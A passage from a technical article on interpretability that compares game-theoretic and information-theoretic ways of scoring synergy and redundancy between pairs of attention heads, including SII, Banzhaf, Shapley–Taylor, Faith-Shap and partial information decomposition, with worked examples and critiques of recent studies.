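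In the running example, each pair has two contexts, with the third head ablated or intact, and each context has a weight of 1/2. Heads A and C have a mixed difference of +1 when B is ablated and 0 when it is intact, so their SII is +1/2. The same calculation gives +1/2 for heads B and C. Heads A and B have a mixed difference of 0 when C is ablated and −1 when it is intact, so their SII is −1/2.

The index can also be read as a change in a Shapley value. Compute the Shapley value of i among the other heads with j always present, compute it again with j always absent, and subtract the second result from the first. The difference is the SII of i and j. For A and C:

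- With C always present, the model succeeds if at least one of A and B is intact. This is an OR pair, so A has a Shapley value of 1/2.
- With C always absent, the model never succeeds, so A has a Shapley value of 0.

The difference is +1/2, as before. For A and B:

- With B always present, the model succeeds exactly when C is intact, so A has a Shapley value of 0.
- With B always absent, A and C form an AND pair, so A has a Shapley value of 1/2.

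The difference is −1/2. A positive SII means that a head receives more credit when its partner is available, and a negative SII means that it receives less. The result is the same whichever head of the pair is labeled i.

### Why average over contexts?

Averaging takes much more computation than measuring a pair once in the intact model. The main argument for it is that any single context can hide an interaction. The running example has this problem in both of the contexts that experimenters most often use:

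| Pair | All other heads ablated | All other heads intact | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| B and C | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| A and B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

Ablating pairs of heads in the intact model shows that A and B are redundant and that C does not interact with either of them, but not that A and B are both useless without C. Restoring pairs in the ablated model shows that C has synergy with both A and B, but misses the redundancy between A and B. Both sets of measurements are correct, but only the average of the two gives a nonzero score for all three pairs.

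Measurements in a single context are still common, partly because they need few runs. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablates attention heads and selected MLP units (called anchors) separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.8 (about 24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The study interprets this as redundancy between the heads and the anchors, but cautions that it is a single, unreplicated measurement. If the effects are losses in score, however, a joint effect smaller than the sum counts as synergy under the sign convention used here, as in the AND pair. Repeating the measurement with other parts of the model ablated would show whether the result holds beyond the intact model.

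One objection is that many of the contexts in the average are very unlike the working model. In a network with 100 of its 144 heads ablated, a mixed difference may reflect how the network breaks more than how it works. Ghorbani and Zou's threshold and Fekete and Bjerva's cut-off both limit how many of these contexts the estimate includes. A researcher can also restrict N to a small set of heads and leave the rest of the model intact, as in the ten-head IOI experiment. There, the average covers only contexts in which at least 134 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads work. However, this restriction leaves interactions with heads outside the set undetected.

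### Möbius coefficients

The average has a second justification, which becomes clear when the value function is split into separate effects. The Möbius coefficient of a set of heads, which game theorists also call its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the set's score that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. For a set S,

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S.

If v(∅) is 0, the coefficient of a single head is the score it gets on its own. The coefficient of a pair is its mixed difference in the empty context. The coefficient of three heads is the score of all three together, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single heads. The coefficients of all the subsets of S sum to v(S).

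In the running example, no head succeeds alone, so the single-head coefficients are 0. Heads A and B fail together, so the coefficient of AB is also 0. AC and BC each succeed, so their coefficients are +1. The coefficient of ABC is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. It corrects for double counting, because the AC and BC terms add up to 2 but the full model scores only 1. The redundancy between A and B appears only in this three-head term.

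The coefficients are complete, but n heads have 2ⁿ of them, as many as there are scores in the original table. The indices compress them by distributing each coefficient among the heads or pairs in its set. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the heads. Head A gets half of the +1 from AC and a third of the −1 from ABC, which gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The SII gives every pair in a set of k heads the set's coefficient divided by k − 1. The pair AB gets −1/2 from ABC, while the pair AC gets +1 from AC and −1/2 from ABC, which gives +1/2.

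The meaning of a coefficient depends on the value function. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes Harsanyi dividends for the heads of GPT-2 and BERT, using a value function based on entropy, a measure of how variable the heads' outputs are. Under its approximation, the dividend of a pair equals the information that the two heads share. All pairs have positive dividends, which range from about 5.4 to 6.2 in the first layer of GPT-2. A positive dividend here does not show that two heads do a task better together, so these results cannot be compared with mixed differences in a task score.

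### Do the scores add up to the total effect?

Of the four Shapley axioms, the SII keeps linearity, symmetry and dummy in a form suited to pairs, but it does not keep efficiency. In the running example, the Shapley values of the single heads already add up to 1, the model's whole score, and the three SII scores bring the total to 3/2. An SII of +1/2 therefore does not mean that a pair accounts for half of the model's performance.

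The excess grows with the size of the group that has to work together. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a function that equals 1 only if all n features are present. For attention heads, this would be a chain that fails if any head is missing. Every pair then has an SII of 1/(n − 1). In a chain of ten heads, each of the 45 pairs has an SII of 1/9, so the pair scores add up to 5, although the function's value with all ten heads present is only 1.

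The efficiency, linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms determine a unique score for single heads, but not for pairs. Each interaction index therefore needs a further condition, and researchers disagree about which one to impose. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares the main candidates.

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Scores sum to the total effect | Condition that makes it unique |
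|---|---|---|---|
| SII | Yes | No | Recursive axiom, starting from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | Yes | No | Recursive axiom, starting from Banzhaf values |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Yes | Interaction distribution axiom |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | Best weighted fit to v |

The recursive axiom requires a pair's score to equal the change in one member's value when the other is always present instead of always absent. Tsai and colleagues regard it as less natural than the original axioms because it defines pair scores in terms of single-head scores. For attention heads, though, the axiom has a clear experimental meaning, since the pair's score measures how much one head's contribution changes when a researcher removes the other.

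#### Banzhaf interaction

The Banzhaf interaction index scores a pair by averaging its mixed difference over all 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, with equal weight on each. With three heads, this gives the same pair scores as the SII. With more heads, the scores differ because most contexts are of medium size. Among the 142 other heads of GPT-2 small, more than 95% of contexts leave between 59 and 83 intact. The Banzhaf interaction therefore describes how two heads behave when about half of the model's heads are missing.

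The Fourier transform is another way to describe a value function, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find interactions between the heads of Llama-3.1 8B. The Fourier coefficient of a pair is exactly a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction. The paper also gives formulas that convert a full set of Fourier coefficients into Shapley values, the SII and the other indices, so a good enough estimate of the value function can be used to estimate all of them.

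#### Shapley–Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues restore efficiency with the Shapley–Taylor index, which requires a researcher to decide in advance how large a group to score. At order 2, which covers single heads and pairs, each head's score is its denoising effect, v({i}) − v(∅). A pair's score is its mixed difference in the context of the heads that come before both members in a random ordering of all the heads, averaged over orderings.

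In the running example, heads A and C have an interaction score of +2/3. Head B comes before both of them in one-third of the orders, where their mixed difference is 0. In the other two-thirds, the context is empty and their mixed difference is +1. B and C have the same score by the same calculation. A and B score −1/3, because their mixed difference is −1 in the one-third of orders where C comes first and 0 in the rest. The single-head scores are all 0, so the six scores add up to 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

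The interaction distribution axiom assigns effects that need three or more heads entirely to pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that this makes both single-head and pair scores less accurate. A single head's score measures only its effect when no other heads are present, so the pair scores have to include everything the single-head scores leave out.

#### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from a regression that yields the Shapley values. It predicts v(S) as the sum of the scores of the heads in S. The Shapley values are the scores that minimize the weighted squared error, provided that the predictions for no heads and for all heads are exact. Their method, Faith-Shap, adds a term for each pair and keeps the same weights on the subsets.

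In the running example, Faith-Shap gives each head 1/6, AC and BC +1/2 each, and AB −1/2, which add up to 1. With A and C intact, it predicts 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 5/6, while the true value is 1. With A and B intact, it predicts 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/6, while the true value is 0. The prediction is off by 1/6 for each of the six subsets of one or two heads, so the squared errors add up to 1/6.

Additive Shapley values do much worse. They predict 2/3 for C alone, which scores 0, and their total squared error is 2/3. Shapley–Taylor scores are exact for single heads and off by 1/3 for each pair, for a total squared error of 1/3. Adding pair terms cuts the total squared error to a quarter of the additive figure if the scores are chosen for fit, and to half if they follow Shapley–Taylor.

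The table compares all the scores in the running example. The Banzhaf row lists each individual head's average contribution over all contexts.

| Index | A | B | C | AC | BC | AB | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and SII | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf values and interactions | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
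| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

A researcher who prefers the SII can still make the scores add up to the correct total. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the usual correction, which subtracts half the sum of each head's pair scores from its Shapley value. For C this gives 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. In this example, the corrected scores match Faith-Shap's.

### The choice of index can change the sign

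The indices agree on the sign of every pair in the running example, but that is not guaranteed. They are all weighted averages of the same mixed differences, and they distribute the weight very differently. For a pair in a group of ten heads, these are the shares of the weight on contexts of three sizes:

| Index | None of the other eight intact | Four intact | All eight intact |
|---|---|---|---|
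| SII | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.4% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Shapley–Taylor | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| Faith-Shap | 5% | 15% | 5% |

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which this matters. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two, so one person alone achieves nothing. A group of two or more achieves 1 per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because two people do not always cooperate well. The mixed difference of any two people is +1.9 when nobody else is present, because together they make the task possible. It is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with two or more.

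Of the 512 contexts, 502 have a mixed difference of −0.1, so a researcher would probably want the pair's score to be near −0.1. The Banzhaf interaction is −0.114 and Faith-Shap is −0.091, which both indicate redundancy. The SII is exactly 0, or neutral, because the empty context has as much weight as all the contexts of any other size combined. Shapley–Taylor gives even more weight to small contexts, and its score of +0.1 indicates synergy.

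This makes it risky to compare studies that use different indices. It also weakens the appeal to axioms, because all four indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy, yet these three axioms do not determine even the sign of the interaction. For attention heads, it is better to choose an index based on the kind of ablation a researcher wants to predict. Testing whether a small circuit works on its own requires an index with enough weight on sparse contexts. Full contexts, which Shapley–Taylor almost ignores, are more useful for predicting the effect of removing a few heads from an otherwise intact model.

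### From words and images to heads

Machine-learning researchers first used these indices on inputs, to find which words or parts of an image jointly affect a prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley–Taylor to a classifier of film reviews and found, for example, a strong interaction between a negation and the word it reverses. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT, and often found them stronger within idioms than between average pairs. The paper calls its score a Shapley–Taylor index, but the score is the size of a single mixed difference with the rest of the input intact. It is not averaged over contexts and has no sign, so it cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy.

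Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, estimated the SII for pairs of words and image patches. Because a negative SII can reflect suppression as well as redundancy, they added a separate redundancy score, which is high if at least one feature has a strong effect and their joint effect is close to that of the stronger one. The score distinguishes interchangeable features from opposing ones but violates the dummy axiom. If one feature adds 1 in every context and the other never has any effect, the pair's SII is 0. But their joint effect equals that of the stronger feature, so the pair gets the same redundancy score as a true OR pair.

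Dhamdhere and colleagues have a more basic objection to the SII, which is that opposite interactions can cancel. Suppose the model succeeds if at least two of three heads are intact. Any two heads have a mixed difference of +1 when the third is ablated, because both are needed, and −1 when it is intact, because either is enough. The SII of every pair is therefore 0, as it would be for heads that never interact. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair +1/3, but only because it weights the case where the third head is ablated twice as heavily as the case where it is intact. Faith-Shap also gives 0. The SII has the same problem with a three-way XOR, in which the model succeeds if an odd number of heads is intact. Different weights would change which effect dominates, but a single number can't show both the synergy and the redundancy.

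## The case that one number per pair is not enough

One reason to want more than a single number per pair is that opposite interactions can cancel out. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues that signed scores in general mix up three kinds of contribution: what a head adds whatever the other heads do, what it adds only if others are missing, and what it adds only with their help. The paper proposes recording the extremes over all contexts instead of the average.

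### A head's best and worst contexts

The paper combines a head's denoising effect, which is its gain in the empty context, with its smallest and largest gains over all contexts:

- uniqueness: U = smallest gain
- redundancy: R = empty-context gain − smallest gain
- synergy: S = largest gain − empty-context gain

U, R and S add up to the largest gain. R and S cannot be negative, because the search includes the empty context. U is negative if the head does harm in some context, as name mover 9.6 does in the paper's IOI experiment.

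These definitions come from Hi-Fi, a regression method that Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues developed to measure how much each input variable helps to predict a target (*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, 2024). Hi-Fi fits a new regression for every set of variables. The 2026 version, Stochastic Hi-Fi, keeps the trained model fixed and replaces the parts left out of a set with background values, so it measures what the trained model uses rather than what a new model could learn.

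The table applies the definitions to the earlier examples.

| Head | Shapley value | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head of the AND pair | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either head of the OR pair | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either of two independent heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C in the running example | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B in the running example | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any head when two of three are needed | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

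The first three rows are the best argument for the method, since they have the same Shapley value but different U/R/S profiles. In the last three rows, the Shapley values differ but the profiles are the same, even though the model cannot work without head C, while heads A and B can replace each other. R does not capture the redundancy between A and B because it counts only drops below the empty-context gain, and A's gain in the empty context is zero.

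The search also identifies the context where each extreme occurs, which an average cannot do. Head A has its largest gain when C is intact and B is ablated, which shows that A depends on C. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues likewise list the variables that raise or lower each variable's contribution.

### Two numbers for each pair

The paper applies the same idea to pairs, using the mixed difference. A pair's synergy, S_ij, is its largest mixed difference over all contexts, or 0 if none is positive. Its redundancy, R_ij, is the size of its most negative mixed difference, or 0 if none is negative.

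In the running example, A and C have a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0, as do B and C, while A and B have a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 1. When the model needs two of three heads, every pair scores 1 on both measures, so reporting both reveals interactions that the SII hides. Subtracting one score from the other loses this information, and the paper's own map of IOI head pairs does this by plotting S_ij − R_ij. On such a map, a pair with a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1 would look the same as a pair that never interacts.

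If N contains only two heads, the pair has a single context, so the two numbers contain no more information than the mixed difference. The method adds information only through differences between contexts.

### The XOR theorem

The paper's main theoretical result concerns a model that takes three random bits and correctly outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its error is 0 when it has all three bits. The experimenter removes a bit by replacing it with a random one. Whether one, two or all three bits are removed, the model is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2.

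If v is the negative of the error, it is 0 when all three inputs are present and −1/2 otherwise. So although the model computes the XOR of the bits' values, v acts as an AND over which bits are present. Adding an input raises v by 1/2 when the other two are present and by 0 otherwise, so each input's profile is U = 0, R = 0, S = 1/2.

By the theorem, pairwise indices fail here in one of two ways. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair 0, which hides the three-way effect. The SII gives every pair +1/4 or −1/4, which makes the three-way effect look like pairwise effects.

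The first claim depends on the order of the index, which is the size of the largest group it scores. The values below are calculated directly from v as defined above and are not in the paper.

| Index | Each input | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and SII | 1/6 | 1/4 | not scored |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | not scored |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | not scored |
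| Faith-Shap, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A pair's mixed difference is 1/2 if the third input is present and 0 if it is absent. The SII weights these two contexts equally, which gives 1/4. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/6, because the third input comes before both members of the pair in one-third of the orderings. Faith-Shap's pair scores of 1/4 give the best fit to v, but the fit also gives each input a score of −1/12, as if every input did harm. At order 3, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap have enough terms to match v exactly, so they assign the whole effect to the triple.

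The pairs therefore score 0 only when the index also scores the triple, and the triple's score then accounts for the full effect. The theorem refers to "order two", but this step of its proof covers indices computed to order three or higher.

The negative values in the second claim arise because the proof calculates U, R and S from the squared error but the SII from the model's raw output. The average output is 1/2 until all three bits are known, and then becomes 1 or 0. An SII of −1/4 therefore means that the correct output is 0, not that the inputs are redundant. If the SII is also calculated from the squared error, it is always +1/4, which correctly indicates synergy.

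The narrower conclusion that pair scores alone can mislead still holds. Suppose each of three pairs separately adds 1/4 whenever both its members are present. Every pair then has an SII of 1/4, as in the XOR example, but each pair is useful without the third input, which is not true of any pair in the XOR example. The paper's pair scores have the same limitation. If each pair separately adds 1/2, S_ij is 1/2 and R_ij is 0, as in the XOR example. Telling these cases apart requires either a score for the triple or the separate mixed differences in each context. The paper describes the theorem as an exact failure in one minimal case, not a general impossibility.

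### Tests on data with known structure

The paper also trains small networks on the XOR task, with a fourth input that has no effect. It divides |U| + S_ij + R_ij by the size of each index's pair score. The ratio is about 411 for the SII, 412 for Faith-Shap and 320 for Shapley–Taylor. The paper presents these ratios as evidence of how much signal the pair scores lose.

With exact values, the numerator is 1/2, so the ratio should be 2 for the SII and order-2 Faith-Shap and 3 for order-2 Shapley–Taylor, far below 411. Averaging over inputs may explain the discrepancy. If the indices use the raw output, pair scores of +1/4 and −1/4 occur equally often and nearly cancel, which leaves a tiny denominator. The ratio of 411 is therefore weak evidence that pair scores cannot represent the effect.

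A second test is more informative. Its data have eight inputs with known roles, namely a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and one input that acts alone. These are the average correlations between the estimates and the true roles over five runs:

| Quantity | Single inputs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 0.98 | not scored |
| Synergy | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Redundancy | 0.19 | 0.26 |

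The method detected uniqueness and synergy well but barely detected redundancy. The single-input correlation for redundancy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.46. This is a serious weakness for work on attention heads, where backup heads make redundancy one of the main things to detect.

### What a maximum over contexts costs

Averaging over many contexts cancels much of the measurement error, but taking the maximum selects contexts where the error is large. Suppose a pair in a group of ten heads never interacts, and the measured mixed difference in each of its 256 contexts has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average would be off by about 0.003, but the largest value would be about 0.14 and the most negative about −0.14, so the pair would appear both synergistic and redundant. In a group of 26 heads, which has 16.8 million contexts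 per pair, the extremes would be about ±0.27. The inflation would usually be smaller in practice, because researchers score different contexts on the same prompts and the errors are therefore partly shared.

The paper bounds these errors. If the measured score of every subset is within ε of its true value, a head's R and S are within 4ε of theirs. But for a score that ranges from 0 to 1, the paper's formula requires 2,124 background samples for each of the 1,024 subsets to achieve an ε of 0.05 with 95% confidence, and R and S could still be off by as much as 0.2.

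With larger groups, researchers can test only some contexts, which causes the opposite error. They may miss the context in which a head gains least and overestimate U, or miss the one in which it gains most and underestimate S. An estimate from a noisy sample of contexts can therefore be wrong in either direction.

Even an exact maximum does not show how common the interaction is across contexts. Suppose two heads in a group of ten have a mixed difference of +1 in one context, where four of the other heads are intact, and 0 in the other 255 contexts. Their S_ij is 1, the same as for an AND pair that interacts in every context, while their SII is 1/630. Both numbers are correct, but S_ij would badly mislead a researcher who wants to predict the effect of ordinary ablations.

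Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues protect against chance extremes by building each context one variable at a time. They add a variable only if it changes the gain by more than a shuffled copy of it would, and they correct for the number of variables tested. For attention heads, a researcher could find the extreme context on one set of prompts and measure the mixed difference in that context again on another set. A researcher who already has the full table of scores could also report a pair's average mixed difference, both extremes and the share of contexts with each sign without running the model again.

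### Splitting information into parts

The terms unique, redundant and synergistic come from partial information decomposition (PID), a branch of information theory. PID starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. For two sources and a target, it divides the information into four parts:

- information from source 1 = unique to 1 + redundant
- information from source 2 = unique to 2 + redundant
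- information from both together = unique to 1 + unique to 2 + redundant + synergistic

If the target is the XOR of two random bits, neither bit alone gives any information about it, but the two together determine it, so all the information is synergistic. Most cases are less clear because there are three equations for four unknowns. The equations determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which equals the mixed difference when v is the information about the target. Separating the two requires another rule, and researchers disagree about which to use.

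Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare the rules. When the target is the AND of two random bits, each bit provides 0.31 bits of information and both together provide 0.81. Synergy must exceed redundancy by 0.19, but the individual amounts depend on the rule:

| Rule | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.19 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.08 | 0.27 |
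| Minimum mutual information (MMI) | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Van Santen and colleagues consider both the Hi-Fi and MMI answers defensible in this case. Hi-Fi gives the smallest redundancy and synergy of any decomposition without negative parts, and MMI gives the largest.

Each rule also does badly in some cases. With two sources, Hi-Fi never reports both redundancy and synergy. Suppose each source contains a shared bit and a private bit, and the target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the private ones. The one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy cancel, so Hi-Fi reports neither. Its 2026 successor criticises signed scores for the same fault. MMI has the opposite problem, because it sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' individual information about the target. If the sources are independent bits and the target is both of them, MMI reports one bit of redundancy and one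 of synergy, although the sources share no information.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies partial information decomposition (PID) with the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule to the outputs of attention and MLP modules, so its synergy values are the highest that any decomposition without negative parts would allow. Another rule could give much lower values from the same outputs.

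A more basic limitation of PID is that it describes how variables are related, which may not reveal how a model works. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues construct an example in which two variables are synergistic only because they are correlated with each other, and another in which the target depends on the product of two independent variables. Only the second synergy is part of the formula that produces the target. Van Santen and colleagues argue more generally that a claim that two sources act jointly on a target needs assumptions from outside the data. Ablating attention heads can supply some of the missing evidence.

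### Synergy in the recorded activity of heads

The largest study of this kind is by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They used integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID to signals that change over time. While a model generated 100 tokens in response to a prompt, they recorded the size of each head's output at every token. They used these recordings to calculate synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, then averaged each head's values across its pairs. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

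Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Ablating heads in order of rank, starting with the most synergistic, changed the models' output more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

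These interventions show that the high-ranking heads are important, but they don't show that the heads interact, because the joint damage isn't compared with the sum of the damage from each head alone. The high-ranking heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, so the comparison with random heads doesn't separate synergy from the effect of layer. A fairer control would use random heads from the same layers.

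The measure is also very different from a mixed difference. It uses the size of a head's output but ignores the direction, which determines what the head writes to the residual stream. Two heads could therefore have similar recordings while writing unrelated information. Subtracting the ranks also brings back the problem of a single signed number, because a head with high synergy and high redundancy can get the same score as a head with little of either.

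*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) treats these results more favourably and describes the synergistic core as causally necessary for tasks that require integration. It also acknowledges that a full decomposition over all of a model's units is intractable, which is why the analysis uses pairs. Information decomposition therefore does not avoid the problem of larger groups that the XOR example illustrates.

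Some studies use "synergy" and "redundancy" in a different sense. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) classifies the heads of models that process both images and text. It calls heads redundant if they carry very little information, and synergy heads if they are neither redundant nor specific to images or text. Synergy here refers to combining two kinds of input within one head, so a synergy head need not interact with any other head.

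### Entropies of attention patterns

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computed the entropy-based Harsanyi dividends mentioned earlier without ablating any heads. He ran models on 500 school mathematics problems and recorded which positions each head attended to most. The value of a set of heads, which he calls its energy, is the joint entropy of the positions recorded for those heads.

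This definition fixes the sign of every pair in advance. With H for entropy, the Möbius formula gives heads i and j a dividend of

H(i, j) − H(i) − H(j),

which is minus their mutual information and can never be positive. Bouchaffra gives the formula with the opposite sign, so that every dividend is the mutual information itself and can never be negative. His appendix derives an energy of minus the entropy, which would justify this sign, but drops the minus in the next line. With either sign, the dividends cannot distinguish synergistic pairs from redundant ones. Bouchaffra interprets positive dividends as synergy, and by that rule two identical heads would have as much synergy as their entropy allows. Yet he describes the uniformly high values in BERT's first layer as redundancy.

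The reported values also appear to reflect the number of problems. The entropy of 500 observations cannot exceed ln 500, or about 6.215, and almost every pair in BERT's first layer has a dividend of 6.215. Any two heads would have this dividend if each had a different pattern for every problem. Shuffling one head's patterns between problems would destroy any real relationship between the heads but leave the dividend unchanged.

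The same ceiling could explain Bouchaffra's main finding, that every group of three heads he tested has a negative dividend. For heads 0, 1 and 2 in the first layer of GPT-2, the dividend is −5.403. If heads 0 and 2 have a different pattern for every problem and head 1 repeats some of its patterns, the dividend is minus the entropy of head 1. That would also fit the layer's lowest pair dividends, about 5.4. The negative values may therefore show only that 500 problems are too few to estimate how such varied patterns are related.

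Bouchaffra's pruning experiment involves intervention, but it tests the importance of individual heads, not their interactions. He scored each GPT-2 head by its own entropy plus half its mutual information with every other head in its layer, then removed the lowest-scoring 20%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 after removing random heads. The score therefore gives some indication of which heads can be removed, but it can miss important heads with fixed attention patterns. For example, a head that always attends to the first token scores 0, because it has no entropy and shares no information with other heads, even if removing it would greatly change the model's answers.

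## What linear attribution leaves out, and when it matters

Whether pairs of heads need their own scores depends on how much additive scores miss. Additive scores can misestimate the effect of a single head. Researchers have worked mainly on this error and have reduced it a great deal since 2024. But additive scores still mispredict some joint ablations, even when every single-head effect is exact, because they have no term for joint effects.

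### Both errors in one formula

Give each head a dial that runs smoothly from 1 (intact) to 0 (ablated), so that the score v depends on all the dials. If a researcher removes a set of heads from the intact model, a second-order Taylor expansion estimates the loss in score as

Σ gᵢ − ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ − Σ Hᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the score along head i's dial. Hᵢᵢ is the rate at which this slope changes as the same dial moves, and Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which it changes as head j's dial moves. The first two sums run over the removed heads, and the third runs over pairs of removed heads. The H values form the Hessian matrix, with the Hᵢᵢ on its diagonal.

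Attribution patching keeps only the first sum. The first error comes from dropping the diagonal terms and the higher-order terms that involve only one head, and the second comes from dropping the off-diagonal terms. With all other heads active, the mixed difference is D(i) + D(j) − D(i, j), where D is the damage from an ablation. Substituting the expansion for each D cancels the slopes and the diagonal terms, leaving only Hᵢⱼ. Any method that adds up single-head scores therefore gives every pair a mixed difference of 0, even if it measures each head by exact patching.

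Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a case that involves no approximation. On the Greater-Than task, they ablated two early MLPs of GPT-2 small, separately and together. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The additive prediction is 0.216 too small because each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated.

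In general, the damage from ablating any set of heads provably equals the sum of the effects of noising each head alone, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more heads in the set. For a circuit of 26 heads, an additive score sets about 67 million of these interaction terms to 0.

### The running example with dials

In the running example, the model succeeds when C and at least one of A and B are intact. With dials a, b and c, a smooth formula that agrees with the earlier table is

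v = c(a + b − ab).

At the intact model, the slopes are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. These slopes equal the exact effects of removing each head, so the first error is zero. The table compares the actual loss with two predictions.

| Heads removed | Slopes only | Slopes and pair terms | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
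| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The slopes predict that removing both A and B leaves the formula's value unchanged, but removing them reduces it to zero. A diagonal correction doesn't change the prediction, because each dial enters the formula only to the first power, so all three Hᵢᵢ are 0. The off-diagonal term for A and B, which is −1, accounts for the loss.

The additive prediction fails for only one of the seven removals. Adding the pair terms corrects that failure but overestimates the loss when all three heads are removed, because that case also requires a three-head term.

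The Hessian's pair terms also depend on context. At the intact model, they are the mixed differences with all other heads intact, and at the fully ablated model, they are the mixed differences with all other heads ablated. Second derivatives taken at one point therefore give no more information than ablating the pair in one context.

### Averaging gradients spreads the interaction around

EAP-IG averages gradients along a path from corrupted to clean, which might recover the lost interactions, but the result depends on what moves along the path. If only head A moves while B and C stay intact, the slope for A is 0 throughout, so the average is 0, which is A's exact single effect. If all three dials move together from 0 to 1, the slope for A at position t is t(1 − t), which averages to 1/6, and the averages for B and C are 1/6 and 2/3.

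These are the Shapley values. Moving everything together includes the interactions but divides them among the heads, so they can't be distinguished from individual effects. Adding the scores of A and B gives a predicted loss of 1/3 for removing both, compared with the true loss of 1. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang draw the same distinction between averaging for one head and averaging for all at once, and point out that EAP-IG, which moves everything together, mixes interactions between components into its edge scores.

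### A strong edge marks a path

EAP scores each edge by estimating how much the answer would change if the receiver read the sender's corrupted output instead of the clean one. The score doesn't measure synergy, although a high score is easy to mistake for synergy because an edge joins two heads.

In a simple chain, where C's signal reaches the output only through A, removing A makes C useless, so the edge from C to A is strong and the pair is synergistic. A backup head B can make the edge strong without synergy between A and C. Suppose B is inactive whenever A is present, even when A copies the wrong name, and takes over only when A is removed. This arrangement produces exactly the values of v in the running example. Corrupting the edge from C to A makes A copy the wrong name while B stays inactive, so the score falls from 1 to 0 and the edge gets the largest possible EAP score. But if A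 is removed, B uses the signal from C instead. With B intact, C therefore contributes 1 whether or not A is present, and the mixed difference of A and C is 0.

Heads can also be redundant without an edge between them. Heads in the same layer, such as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, read the residual stream before either has written to it, so no edge can connect them.

### Where the curvature comes from

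Parallel heads interact only because the layers after them are nonlinear. Heads in a chain would interact even in a linear model, because removing the later head blocks the earlier head's path through it. The nonlinearity in the later layers has several sources.

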